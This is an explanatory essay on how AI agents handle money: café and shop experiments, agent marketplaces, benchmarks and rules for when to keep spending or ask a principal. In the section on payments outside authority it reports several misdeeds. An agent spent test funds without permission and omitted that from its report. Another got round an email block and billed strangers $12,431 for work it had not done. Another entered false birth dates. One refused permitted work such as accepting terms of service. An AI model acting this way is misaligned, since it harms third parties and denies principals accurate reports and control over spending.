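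Telling an agent the actual price of a call may work better than giving it a general warning. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), stating the cost of each call improved Claude Haiku 4.5's net results on 200 questions, although changes to how the test handled badly formatted answers explain part of the gain. But *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that models often failed to adjust their tool use to its cost. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 used a tool almost as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions. It used the tool 32% of the time and scored 0.85, the same as without the tool, while the best allocation used it 39% of the time and scored 0.94.

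Showing agents their remaining budget can make them spend more. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult questions to research on the web. Raising its limit from 30 searches to 100 only increased its average use from 13.8 to 14.2 searches, and it still got 87% of the questions wrong. It often stopped because it had accepted an answer too early or got stuck. Showing it a running count of its remaining budget, with advice on how to use that budget, raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. The count alone may not explain the improvement.

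EcoAgent-Bench can't show how much visible prices matter, because its agents always saw them. Rerunning the deep-research tasks with the prices hidden would help. If GPT-5.4 still used no tools on most of the tasks, the cause would have to be something other than price.

**Unmeasured quality.** Agents may spend too little when the quality they would be paying for isn't measured. The shopping experiments fit this explanation well. Agents will pay a lot for quality that appears as a rating, and they choose by price when the ratings match. They are therefore likely to give too little weight to costs that a shop page rarely shows, such as repairs. The deep-research tool presents a similar problem, because its price is listed as 260 units but the agent has to estimate how much the research would improve its answer.

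Adding more ratings won't necessarily fix this. Cherep and colleagues note that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of product quality. An agent would be better able to predict whether a cheap product will cost more later if it used failure rates, warranty claims or the principal's own past returns.

**Training.** Direct evidence that training makes agents too frugal is thin. Kireyev found large differences within one family of models. GPT-5.4 valued a review point at $107, its Mini version at $222 and its Nano version at $500. How OpenAI built these models presumably affected the balance between price and quality, but the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of size. Training also doesn't always push agents towards saving, since some models overused tools in the test by Sun, Liu and colleagues.

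In that study, a simple classifier could usually predict from a model's internal activity, before the model began to answer, whether it would need a tool. The model therefore had useful information about its own limits but often failed to act on it, which suggests a failure that training might correct. Practice with budgets may not fix this in every setting, however. *AllocBench* (2026) found that training a model to allocate an abstract budget can fail to improve its decisions about which reusable software tools are worth building.

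## AI agents that spend too much

In EcoAgent-Bench, GPT-5.4 passed up useful paid research, while the other two models often exceeded their budgets. An agent can also waste money while staying well under its budget, by buying things nobody needs, continuing to work after the work has stopped being useful, or paying more than the seller would have accepted.

Suppose a hotel manager asks an agent to buy towels and sets a cap of $5,000. The hotel needs 120 towels, and a good supplier sells them for $11 each, or $1,320 in total.

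| Kind of overspending | What the agent does | Does the cap prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded goods | Orders 400 towels at $11 each | No, because the order comes to $4,400 |
| Growing work | Spends $600 on tokens comparing fabrics | No, because the cap covers towels and not running costs |
| Poor bargain | Pays $15 a towel | No, because the order comes to $1,800 |
| Payment outside its authority | Adds $900 of bathrobes | No, because the total is only $2,220 |

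A cap of $1,500 would stop all of these purchases, though not the spending on tokens. But to choose that figure, the manager would first have to find out what towels cost, which is part of the agent's job.

### Gloves, eggs and candles

Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on its office shop in 2025, opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an AI agent called Mona in charge. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of $21,000. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Human baristas serve the coffee and get Mona's instructions through Slack messages.

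Mona handled much of the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with only a handful of employees. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

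Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the cause was Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. This could explain the gloves if Mona bought them in several batches. It doesn't explain the eggs, because a full record of past orders wouldn't necessarily show that the kitchen had no stove.

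Mona ordered the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones were spoiling too quickly. Canned tomatoes keep for years, but they don't belong in a fresh sandwich. A list of past orders would have prevented duplicate purchases, and a list of kitchen equipment would have prevented the egg order. Mona could have avoided the tomato order only by checking it against the menu, which had no dish that used canned tomatoes.

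The same weakness can lead to spending too little. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. If a café loses $40 on stale bread one day and $60 in sandwich sales the next, the second error adds to the first instead of offsetting it.

The cost of an unneeded order depends on whether the goods can be used later or returned. At two napkins per purchase and ten purchases a day, 6,000 napkins last 300 days. They tie up cash and fill a cupboard, but the café may eventually use them all. Eggs and bread spoil within days or weeks, so most of the money spent on a surplus is lost. An agent that isn't sure how much it needs should be more careful with perishable goods and with anything the seller won't take back.

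Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, which opened in April. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes an agent called Luna that chose the shop's two human employees and decides what to stock, what to charge and when to open. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists the word game Bananagrams and a handful of books about AI among Luna's other choices.

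Surplus candles are harder to avoid than surplus gloves. A café can base its glove order on its number of employees, but Luna has to predict what customers will want, and human shopkeepers get that wrong too. A cautious buyer can order 20 candles, see how many sell in two weeks and then decide whether to order more. This may cost more per candle, but it limits the loss if they don't sell.

An agent that runs a shop can also buy the wrong goods by listening to customers. The agent in Anthropic's office took requests from employees and spent money on tungsten cubes, among other things. An employee who asks for a cube is a customer, not the principal, and may not care whether the shop makes a profit. Another vending machine that Andon Labs helped set up went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated its agent into giving away the entire stock. That agent's mistake was letting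 customers decide how it used its principal's property.

### The café's finances

By early May, the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Landymore's May 12 headline described Mona as driving the café out of business, but three days later PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was much more favourable. A café can have strong sales and still lose money if its costs are higher. Staff at Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained the losses.

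That explanation was less convincing by autumn. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported on November 12 that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded revenue. Unlike setup costs, token costs recur every day. Sales had probably fallen as well. The first $5,700 came in over three to four weeks, or more than $200 a day, and nine sales would have to average over $22 each to match that.

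Suppose nine customers spend $7 each, or $63 in total, and the ingredients cost $20. If Mona's tokens also cost $63 that day, the café loses $20 before paying wages or rent. If the tokens were free, it would make $43, which still wouldn't pay a barista for the day. A human manager would probably cost more than $63 a day. The café therefore has too few customers to support either kind of manager, and comparing Mona's token costs with revenue doesn't by itself show that Mona wastes tokens.

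The San Francisco shop was struggling too. Luna had spent about $13,000 by the end of its first month. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Its two employees work full time with guaranteed pay, so wages stay about the same even when no one comes in.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, emphasises how much the agents do without a human deciding. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI system employs people and runs a business.

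This makes Andon Labs an unusual principal. It learned something about AI agents from the eggs, so it may think the experiment is worth $21,000 even if the café never makes a profit. But it told Mona to run a profitable café, and Mona had no authority to waste money for the sake of research, so by that instruction buying the eggs was overspending. An ordinary café owner whose agent bought the same eggs would not have the research to make up for it.

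### Work that keeps growing

An agent that spends too much on its own work may have nothing to show for it, whereas a café that buys too many napkins still has the napkins.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent called Saul that ran a simple iPhone app for 24 hours. The company gave Saul $350, its own computer and unlimited tokens, and told it to "grow this business as much as possible, now". Saul made several legitimate improvements to the app's code but spent much of the day repeatedly searching for a way to reach new users. The app went from 61 to 66 users and brought in no new revenue.

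Saul's bank and card balances fell by only $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447. The other $347.50 was presumably the cost of running the model, or about 31 cents for each of Saul's 1,129 tool calls. Few managers would stop an employee over 31 cents, yet even if Saul's work brought in all five new users, the day cost about $89 for each one.

An agent's later steps often cost more than its earlier ones. To decide what to do next, the model usually has to read the record of what it has already done, and each step makes that record longer. If every step adds *a* tokens, the total the model reads over *n* steps is:

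*a* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens over ten steps and 10.1 million over 100 steps, about 92 times as much. Saul's model read 320.7 million tokens, an average of about 284,000 for each tool call, which suggests that its record was long. Developers often charge less for text that the model has read before, so the bill may grow more slowly than the amount of reading.

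The agent can also shorten its record by summarising or deleting old text, but if it deletes the wrong line, it may forget that it has already bought gloves. Keeping a separate list of orders avoids this, because the agent can look up one line without rereading everything else it did that month.

The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) also spent more on model use than on purchases. Each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours, they together spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on model use, and earned nothing. Model use averaged $400 per agent, more than the $300 each had to invest.

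Almost all of these agents chose to sleep for most of the three days, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping can save money when there is nothing useful to do, but their waking hours still cost more than their capital.

The instructions are part of the problem. An agent told to "find a cheaper internet contract with the same speed" can tell when it is done, but an agent told to do something "as much as possible" always has another idea to try. The budgets added to the problem because they covered only purchases. An agent with $350 to spend and unlimited tokens has a reason to think for an hour before buying a $5 advertisement, since only the advertisement reduces its balance. If the principal pays for both, $1 of tokens costs the same as $1 of advertising, and the agent should see them in the same account.

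### Poor bargains in Project Deal

An agent can do a sensible amount of work, buy the right thing and still pay too much for it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this in a market where AI agents bought and sold on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees.

In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee had $100 to trade with, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack for a week. They couldn't consult the employees during the negotiations.

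Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the Opus markets was real, but participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants later met to exchange the goods.

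Participants with the stronger model got better prices. Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the markets and estimated that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller. The average price was $20.05, so the buyer's saving was about 12%. One person bought the same broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

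Weak buyers did worst against strong sellers. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63. Part of that $5.55 gap may be due to differences in the goods sold, because it compares average transaction prices. The $2.45 estimate is safer because it compares the same items, but it could still be somewhat too high, since agents weren't randomly assigned to deals and Opus buyers may have been better at finding good ones.

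The average participant bought about 2.7 items in the real market and sold about as many. By Anthropic's estimates, having Opus instead of Haiku would have been worth about $14 to that person ($6.60 on purchases and $7.20 on sales). Paying for the stronger model makes sense if it adds less than $14 to the running costs. But buyers save at sellers' expense, so if everyone upgrades, most of the $14 disappears and everyone still pays the higher running costs.

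The bike purchase also shows how an agent can weaken its own position by revealing its spending cap, which the seller doesn't need to know. When the buyer's agent advertised for a bike in the all-Opus market, it said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for about $75, and the two settled on $65. It isn't clear that the announcement raised the price, but a seller who knows the cap has little reason to start far below it.

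Participants with weaker agents didn't seem to realise they were getting worse deals. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the 11 may have had good reasons, because they were ranking whole bundles of goods. Someone who got a better book through Haiku could reasonably prefer that bundle despite paying $3 more. The survey is also too small to show that people never notice. Still, a price of $24 doesn't look unfair to someone who doesn't know that another agent would have paid $19. Italian public bodies also lacked a price to compare against until they learned what the central agency paid.

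**Telling an agent to bargain hard.** Some participants asked their agents to be friendly because they were trading with colleagues, while others told them to negotiate hard and start low. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Buyers who gave them paid an estimated 56 cents more. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

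The agents could follow instructions about style. One negotiated throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, as its principal had asked. Anthropic didn't assign the aggressive instructions at random, though, and an AI model decided which interviews counted as aggressive. Anthropic also notes some tension between its result and research by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. For a principal who wants a lower price, using a stronger model or giving the agent a realistic target price will probably help more than telling it to be tough.

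One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste exactly, but the agent had not been told that he already had one. He could have said so in a sentence if the agent had been able to ask him. Better bargaining wouldn't have helped, because he would still have ended up with a second snowboard.

### First offers, difficult suppliers and expensive advertising

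Some agents overpay because they stop looking too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times more from responding quickly than from offering better quality. Five of the models in Kireyev's hotel experiment showed a similar tendency.

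Accepting the first offer can be sensible when getting a second one is slow or costly. A homeowner with water coming through the ceiling shouldn't wait for five quotes. But when sellers' agents reply in seconds, waiting for two more offers takes almost no time. If three electricians would charge $240, $200 and $180 for the same work, and each is equally likely to reply first, an agent that always takes the first offer pays about $207 on average, while one that waits for all three can pay $180. If agents always took the first offer, sellers would also soon learn to spend money on answering quickly instead of on doing better work.

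Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether agents can avoid bad deals over a much longer period. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, buying stock from suppliers by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, and others agree to a deal and then try to switch to a worse one. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end of the year, averaged over five attempts.

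In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools steadily throughout the year and buy stock at good prices, either by persisting in negotiations or by finding better suppliers. The top scores have been rising by about $822 a month.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra's score is about a quarter of that. Overpaying suppliers probably accounts for only part of the gap, because an agent can also lose money by setting the wrong prices or leaving the machine empty.

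The score leaves out the cost of running the model, which writes an average of 60 to 100 million tokens in a year-long run. At $10 per million, those tokens would cost $600 to $1,000, not counting the tokens the model reads. That is a modest expense for an agent that ends the year with $15,000, but it could wipe out the profit of one that ends with $900, and the leaderboard would still show that agent as profitable.

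In December, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real customers in which models from three companies came up with their own business ideas and competed to make the most profit. All 15 of the businesses shown lost money. Each had $1,000 in starting capital (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss, five businesses | Implied spending |
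|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | about $698 | $1,013 | about $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | about $1,410 |

The last column adds each model's revenue to its loss. None of the figures include the cost of running the models. Much of Fable's spending went on advertising. Its funeral-programme business made two sales totalling $338 and lost $503, so it spent about $420 for each $169 sale.

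Every sale in the test came through Google Ads, and only 1.7% of Fable's clicks led to a purchase. Faisal says about 4% is typical for human-run businesses. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, close to what Fable spent. This suggests that Fable was paying for visitors its websites couldn't turn into customers. It might have lost less by improving the sites before buying more clicks, although a three-day-old business has little evidence to guide that choice.

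GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it attempted less than any other agent. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted a rule about delivering within 24 hours too strictly. Andon Labs concluded that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". If no available idea was likely to make money, keeping most of the $1,000 was a good decision. But turning away paying customers gave up revenue, and a principal who looked only at the ranking could mistake that for careful management.

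### Payments outside the agent's authority

An agent shouldn't make a payment that its principal never allowed, even to get a good bargain. An OpenAI research agent used test funds without permission and left this out of its report. Failing to report a payment makes the problem worse, because a principal who doesn't know about it can't recover the money, tighten the limits or decide whether to approve it afterwards.

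An agent may overspend because it doesn't know the limit, misjudges whether the limit applies, or treats the limit as an obstacle to finishing the task. If clearer wording stops the overspending, the agent probably misunderstood its authority. If the agent keeps overspending after correctly repeating the limit back, better wording won't be enough, and the payment system has to enforce the limit. When an agent leaves a payment out of its report, there is some reason to suspect it knew the principal would object, but it may also have written a careless summary. Comparing the report with the account records reveals the omission in either case.

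An agent under pressure to make money can misuse payment tools without spending anything. In the seven-agent test by Bottleneck Labs, email providers blocked an agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 because it sent so many messages. It then switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, and billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. The agent had access to Stripe so it could charge real customers, but that access didn't limit whom it could bill or for what.

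Agents also differ in how they handle the formalities of a purchase. In Andon Labs' test of real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Human agents can usually accept such terms, as the roofers did with the shingles, so Astra was probably stricter than necessary. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which a principal's permission to open an account doesn't cover. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do that because it would have been a false statement about identity.

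Some purchases look unauthorised but aren't. In Project Deal, an employee called Mikaela told an agent acting as Mikaela's buyer to get itself one thing for under $5. The agent paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and told the seller they were a gift to itself. The balls stayed in the office on Claude's behalf. Someone who checked the accounts without seeing the instruction might think the agent had spent its principal's money on itself without permission.

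## When to keep paying, stop or ask

The agent that spent a day promoting an iPhone app ran up a large bill in small steps. To avoid that kind of waste, an agent can compare each further payment with what it is likely to add. It should pay the next amount if:

*added chance of success* × *value of success* > *cost of the next amount*

Money already spent doesn't appear in this rule, because stopping won't bring it back.

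Suppose a fault on a shop's checkout page is worth $50 to fix, and each attempt by a coding agent costs $6. There is a 50% chance that the agent can fix the fault, in which case each attempt has a 40% chance of working. Each failure is evidence that the agent can't fix the fault.

| Attempt | Chance that the agent can fix the fault | Chance that this attempt works | Expected gain | Worth $6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
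| First | 50% | 20% | $10.00 | Yes |
| Second | 37.5% | 15% | $7.50 | Yes |
| Third | 26.5% | 10.6% | $5.29 | No |

The agent should stop after two failures, having spent $12 and fixed nothing, because the failures lower the odds that the next attempt will work. The $12 already spent shouldn't affect the decision. If an engineer then points out the faulty line and the chance of success rises to 60%, a third attempt is worth $30, and the agent should make it as long as the $6 cost is within its cap.

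Some payments are useful only together. If a test needs a $4 copy of the database and a $3 server, the agent should compare the full $7 with the value the test would add. The value of success also depends on what would happen without it. If an engineer will otherwise fix the fault tomorrow for $20, a repair today saves that $20 and a day of lost sales, which together may come to less than $50.

### Money already spent

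People often keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. Language models mostly avoid this mistake when a written scenario gives them the facts. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions, was told how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. On average, it gave the division it had chosen $14.41 million if the division had done well and $4.65 million if it had done badly. But when two copies of the model decided together as equals, they kept backing a failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised.

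The model also gave a declining division 69% of a $50 million budget when it played an executive who had championed that division for two decades. The executive's stock options also depended on the division, so the result may reflect divided loyalty as much as money already spent.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. Its scenarios included explicit statements that continuing had poor prospects and quitting was more cost-effective.

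A working agent has to notice this for itself. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a question, a search tool and a record of ten earlier searches, which had either followed a dead end or turned up neutral documents. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end, seven of them by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of trials after the neutral record and 23.5% after the dead end.

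Attributing the same searches to another assistant made no detectable difference, so the agents probably weren't trying to justify their own earlier searches. They may just have continued the pattern in the record. If so, it might help to remove the failed searches, or to let an agent that hasn't seen them decide what to do next.

Agents also carry on after recognising a dead end. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, researchers gave seven agents a search tool that they had broken so that it returned irrelevant text. The agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer.

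Telling the smaller open models how many actions they had left mostly made them wait until the last one. Raising the limit from eight actions to 16 roughly doubled these models' use of the broken tool and made them no more successful.

### Predicting the rest of the bill

To apply the rule for continuing, an agent must estimate how much more it will spend on the task and how likely it is to succeed. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage. They first recorded each model working without a budget. They then replayed the recordings and, at each turn, asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more it would spend. The model could answer "impossible" to indicate that the task could no longer succeed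 within the budget.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Claude Opus 4.7 on the puzzle was second-best at setting ranges, yet its ranges contained the true cost only 46% of the time. Models that completed more tasks weren't reliably better at estimating, although training improved the estimates of some smaller models.

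The models also flagged failure late. After a failing run had used 60% of its budget, they still rated it as feasible more than 70% of the time, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if each run stopped the first time the model rated it "impossible".

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms during successful runs |
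|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

Stopping early reduced the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify that loss depends on what a success is worth. Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail, at a cost of $3 each, and stopping early saves half of that $120 but loses three successes. The firm saves $60, so it comes out ahead only if a success is worth less than $20. If each success is a repair worth $50, the firm loses $150 to save $60.

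The savings are large considering that the warnings usually come late. One reason is that the policy acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have revised that estimate a turn later. The savings were also largest for software repairs and the warehouse, where the researchers had made half of the targets unreachable. The researchers worked from recordings, so the figures leave out the tokens a live agent would spend making the estimates.

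An agent's confidence predicts success much better at the end of a run than halfway through. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured how well confidence distinguished successes from failures on research tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence averaged 0.85 at the end, but no measure averaged more than 0.60 at the halfway point, partly because agents often abandon a poor line of search and recover. The paper recommends letting the agent finish, then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. This suits a 50-cent run better than a $200 one.

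Agents also tend to overestimate their chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time and achieved it 22% of the time. Suppose a repair is worth $50 and each attempt costs $20. An agent that believes it has a 77% chance of success values an attempt at $38.50 and pays for it, but if the true chance is 22%, the attempt is worth only $11. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high. An agent that overestimates its chances can therefore waste money even when it applies the rule for continuing correctly.

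### Do more tokens buy better work?

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 software repairs. Every model's predictions tended to be too low. Their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, so the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the predictions as on the repairs, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on its predictions as on its repairs.

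Part of the difficulty is that the same job can cost different amounts each time. Each model attempted every repair four times, and its most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. In extreme cases, one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, explains in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) that this variation makes it hard for developers to charge a fixed price per result. A small trial may help. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict what a new coding task will cost, and that careful instructions can substantially reduce the cost of some tasks.

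Higher spending didn't reliably produce better repairs. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive attempts, agents viewed and edited the same files far more often. An attempt may become expensive because it is already going badly, so this doesn't prove that a bigger budget is useless.

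The models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 repairs that none of them could do than on the 230 that all of them could. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop.

Large budgets do help on other kinds of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. Results kept improving well beyond the usual budgets on some tests, including the mathematics test FrontierMath, but improved less on others. However, the models could submit unlimited answers, sometimes with feedback on whether an answer was right. An agent that gets only one chance to send a client's report may gain less from a bigger budget.

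Returns can also shrink long before the money runs out. *Infrathon* (2026) tested how well agents could improve the software that AI systems run on. Agents working on whole systems typically reached 90% of their final score after using 41% of the budget, and those working on modules after only 12%. With a $100 budget for a module, an agent would spend $12 to reach 90% of its final score and $88 on the last 10%. That last 10% could be worth $88 for software that runs on thousands of machines, but not for a script that someone will use once. An agent can't know its final score in advance, but it can see when the last $20 has bought almost no improvement.

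### Who should approve more spending?

Ramp, a company that sells spending controls, tested whether coding agents can manage their own token budgets. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* concludes that they can't and that the controls should be outside the agent. Ramp benefits if customers believe this, so the details of its experiments matter.

Ramp gave agents software repairs to do with 50,000 tokens each and showed them a running count of the tokens left. In more than 14,000 messages, the agents never mentioned the budget, and their token use barely changed. They also had a tool for requesting more tokens but never used it in over 5,000 turns. Liu and colleagues had more success when they combined a running count with advice on how to use the budget, so the count alone may not be enough.

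Ramp then had a GPT-5.4 agent decide whether to extend its own budget when it reached the limit. The agent approved the extension 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. A high approval rate may be reasonable, because the agent didn't pay for the extra tokens and refusing them meant giving up on the task. But the state of the work can't explain the 18-point difference between the two wordings.

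Next, Ramp gave the decision to a separate model, along with the task, the files changed, the tests run and the tokens used, but not the agent's assessment of its own work. The model earned one point for extending a run that went on to succeed, nothing for extending one that failed, and half a point for refusing an extension, so extending a run was the better choice only if its chance of success was above 50%.

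The test used 100 runs, half of which would succeed with more tokens. Six models chose correctly whether to extend a run 49% to 67% of the time (guessing would get 50%). GPT-5.4 extended 58% of the runs that would succeed and 60% of those that would fail. When Ramp told the models the true odds for each run, all six got every decision right. So they could do the arithmetic but couldn't judge the odds from the work.

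A short recommendation from "a colleague" also swayed most approvers. Their accuracy was 64% to 100% when the advice was right and 6% to 52% when it was wrong. A coding agent's confident summary could presumably have a similar effect, which is a good reason to leave it out of the request. An approver needs a record of how often similar runs have succeeded. Telling the models only that about half of all runs succeed barely helped.

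A separate overseer can raise costs. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026), a small decision model called Jev oversaw Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 21 tasks. At certain points, Jev could let the agent continue, tell it to investigate or check its work, or end the run. Jev itself cost almost nothing, but the cost per attempt rose by 19% while the pass rate stayed at 73%. One reason is that Jev often called for another check when the work was already correct. Random advice at the same kinds of points produced a similar pass rate without the extra cost.

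Vats also tested a set of fixed rules and a small language model as overseers. Like Jev, they never ended a run, so hopeless runs continued until they reached a time limit or spending cap.

### When to interrupt the principal

The principal often knows things that neither the agent nor an overseer can work out, such as whether there is another $5 to spend. An agent that needs more authority should ask for it if:

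*chance of approval* × *gain if approved* > *cost of interrupting*

In the delivery example, the agent had a $25 cap, and express at $30 would have left the principal $20 better off on average. If the chance of approval is 80%, asking is worth $16. If an interruption takes $5 worth of the principal's time and attention, the agent should ask, and this holds for any chance of approval above 25%.

If the principal is giving a speech and an interruption would cost $50, the agent should buy standard and mention express in its report. If waiting for a reply might mean missing the courier's last collection, the agent should add the expected cost of missing it to the $5.

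A question can also be worth asking when the agent already has the authority to choose. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare the best choice the agent can make now with the best choice it could make after each possible answer. The agent should ask if:

Σ *p*(*y*)*V*(*y*) − *V*₀ > *c*

Here *p*(*y*) is the chance of answer *y*, *V*(*y*) is the expected value of the best choice after that answer, *V*₀ is the expected value of the best choice without asking, and *c* is the cost of the question.

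Suppose the delivery has no cap, but the agent doesn't know whether lateness would cost $200 or $50, and considers them equally likely. The expected total is $31.25 for express and $37 for standard, so without asking it would choose express. If it asked, it would choose express at $32 if lateness cost $200 and standard at $22 if lateness cost $50, for an average of $27. The answer is worth the $4.25 difference, so the agent shouldn't ask if asking costs $5. If the same answer applied to ten parcels, it would be worth $42.50.

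Dong and colleagues tested this method with two models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But the model has to estimate the probabilities itself, and another team had less success with an adapted version.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler approach, limiting the number of questions an agent can ask. Eight models worked on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. With no limit, the agents scored 49.4 out of 100 on average.

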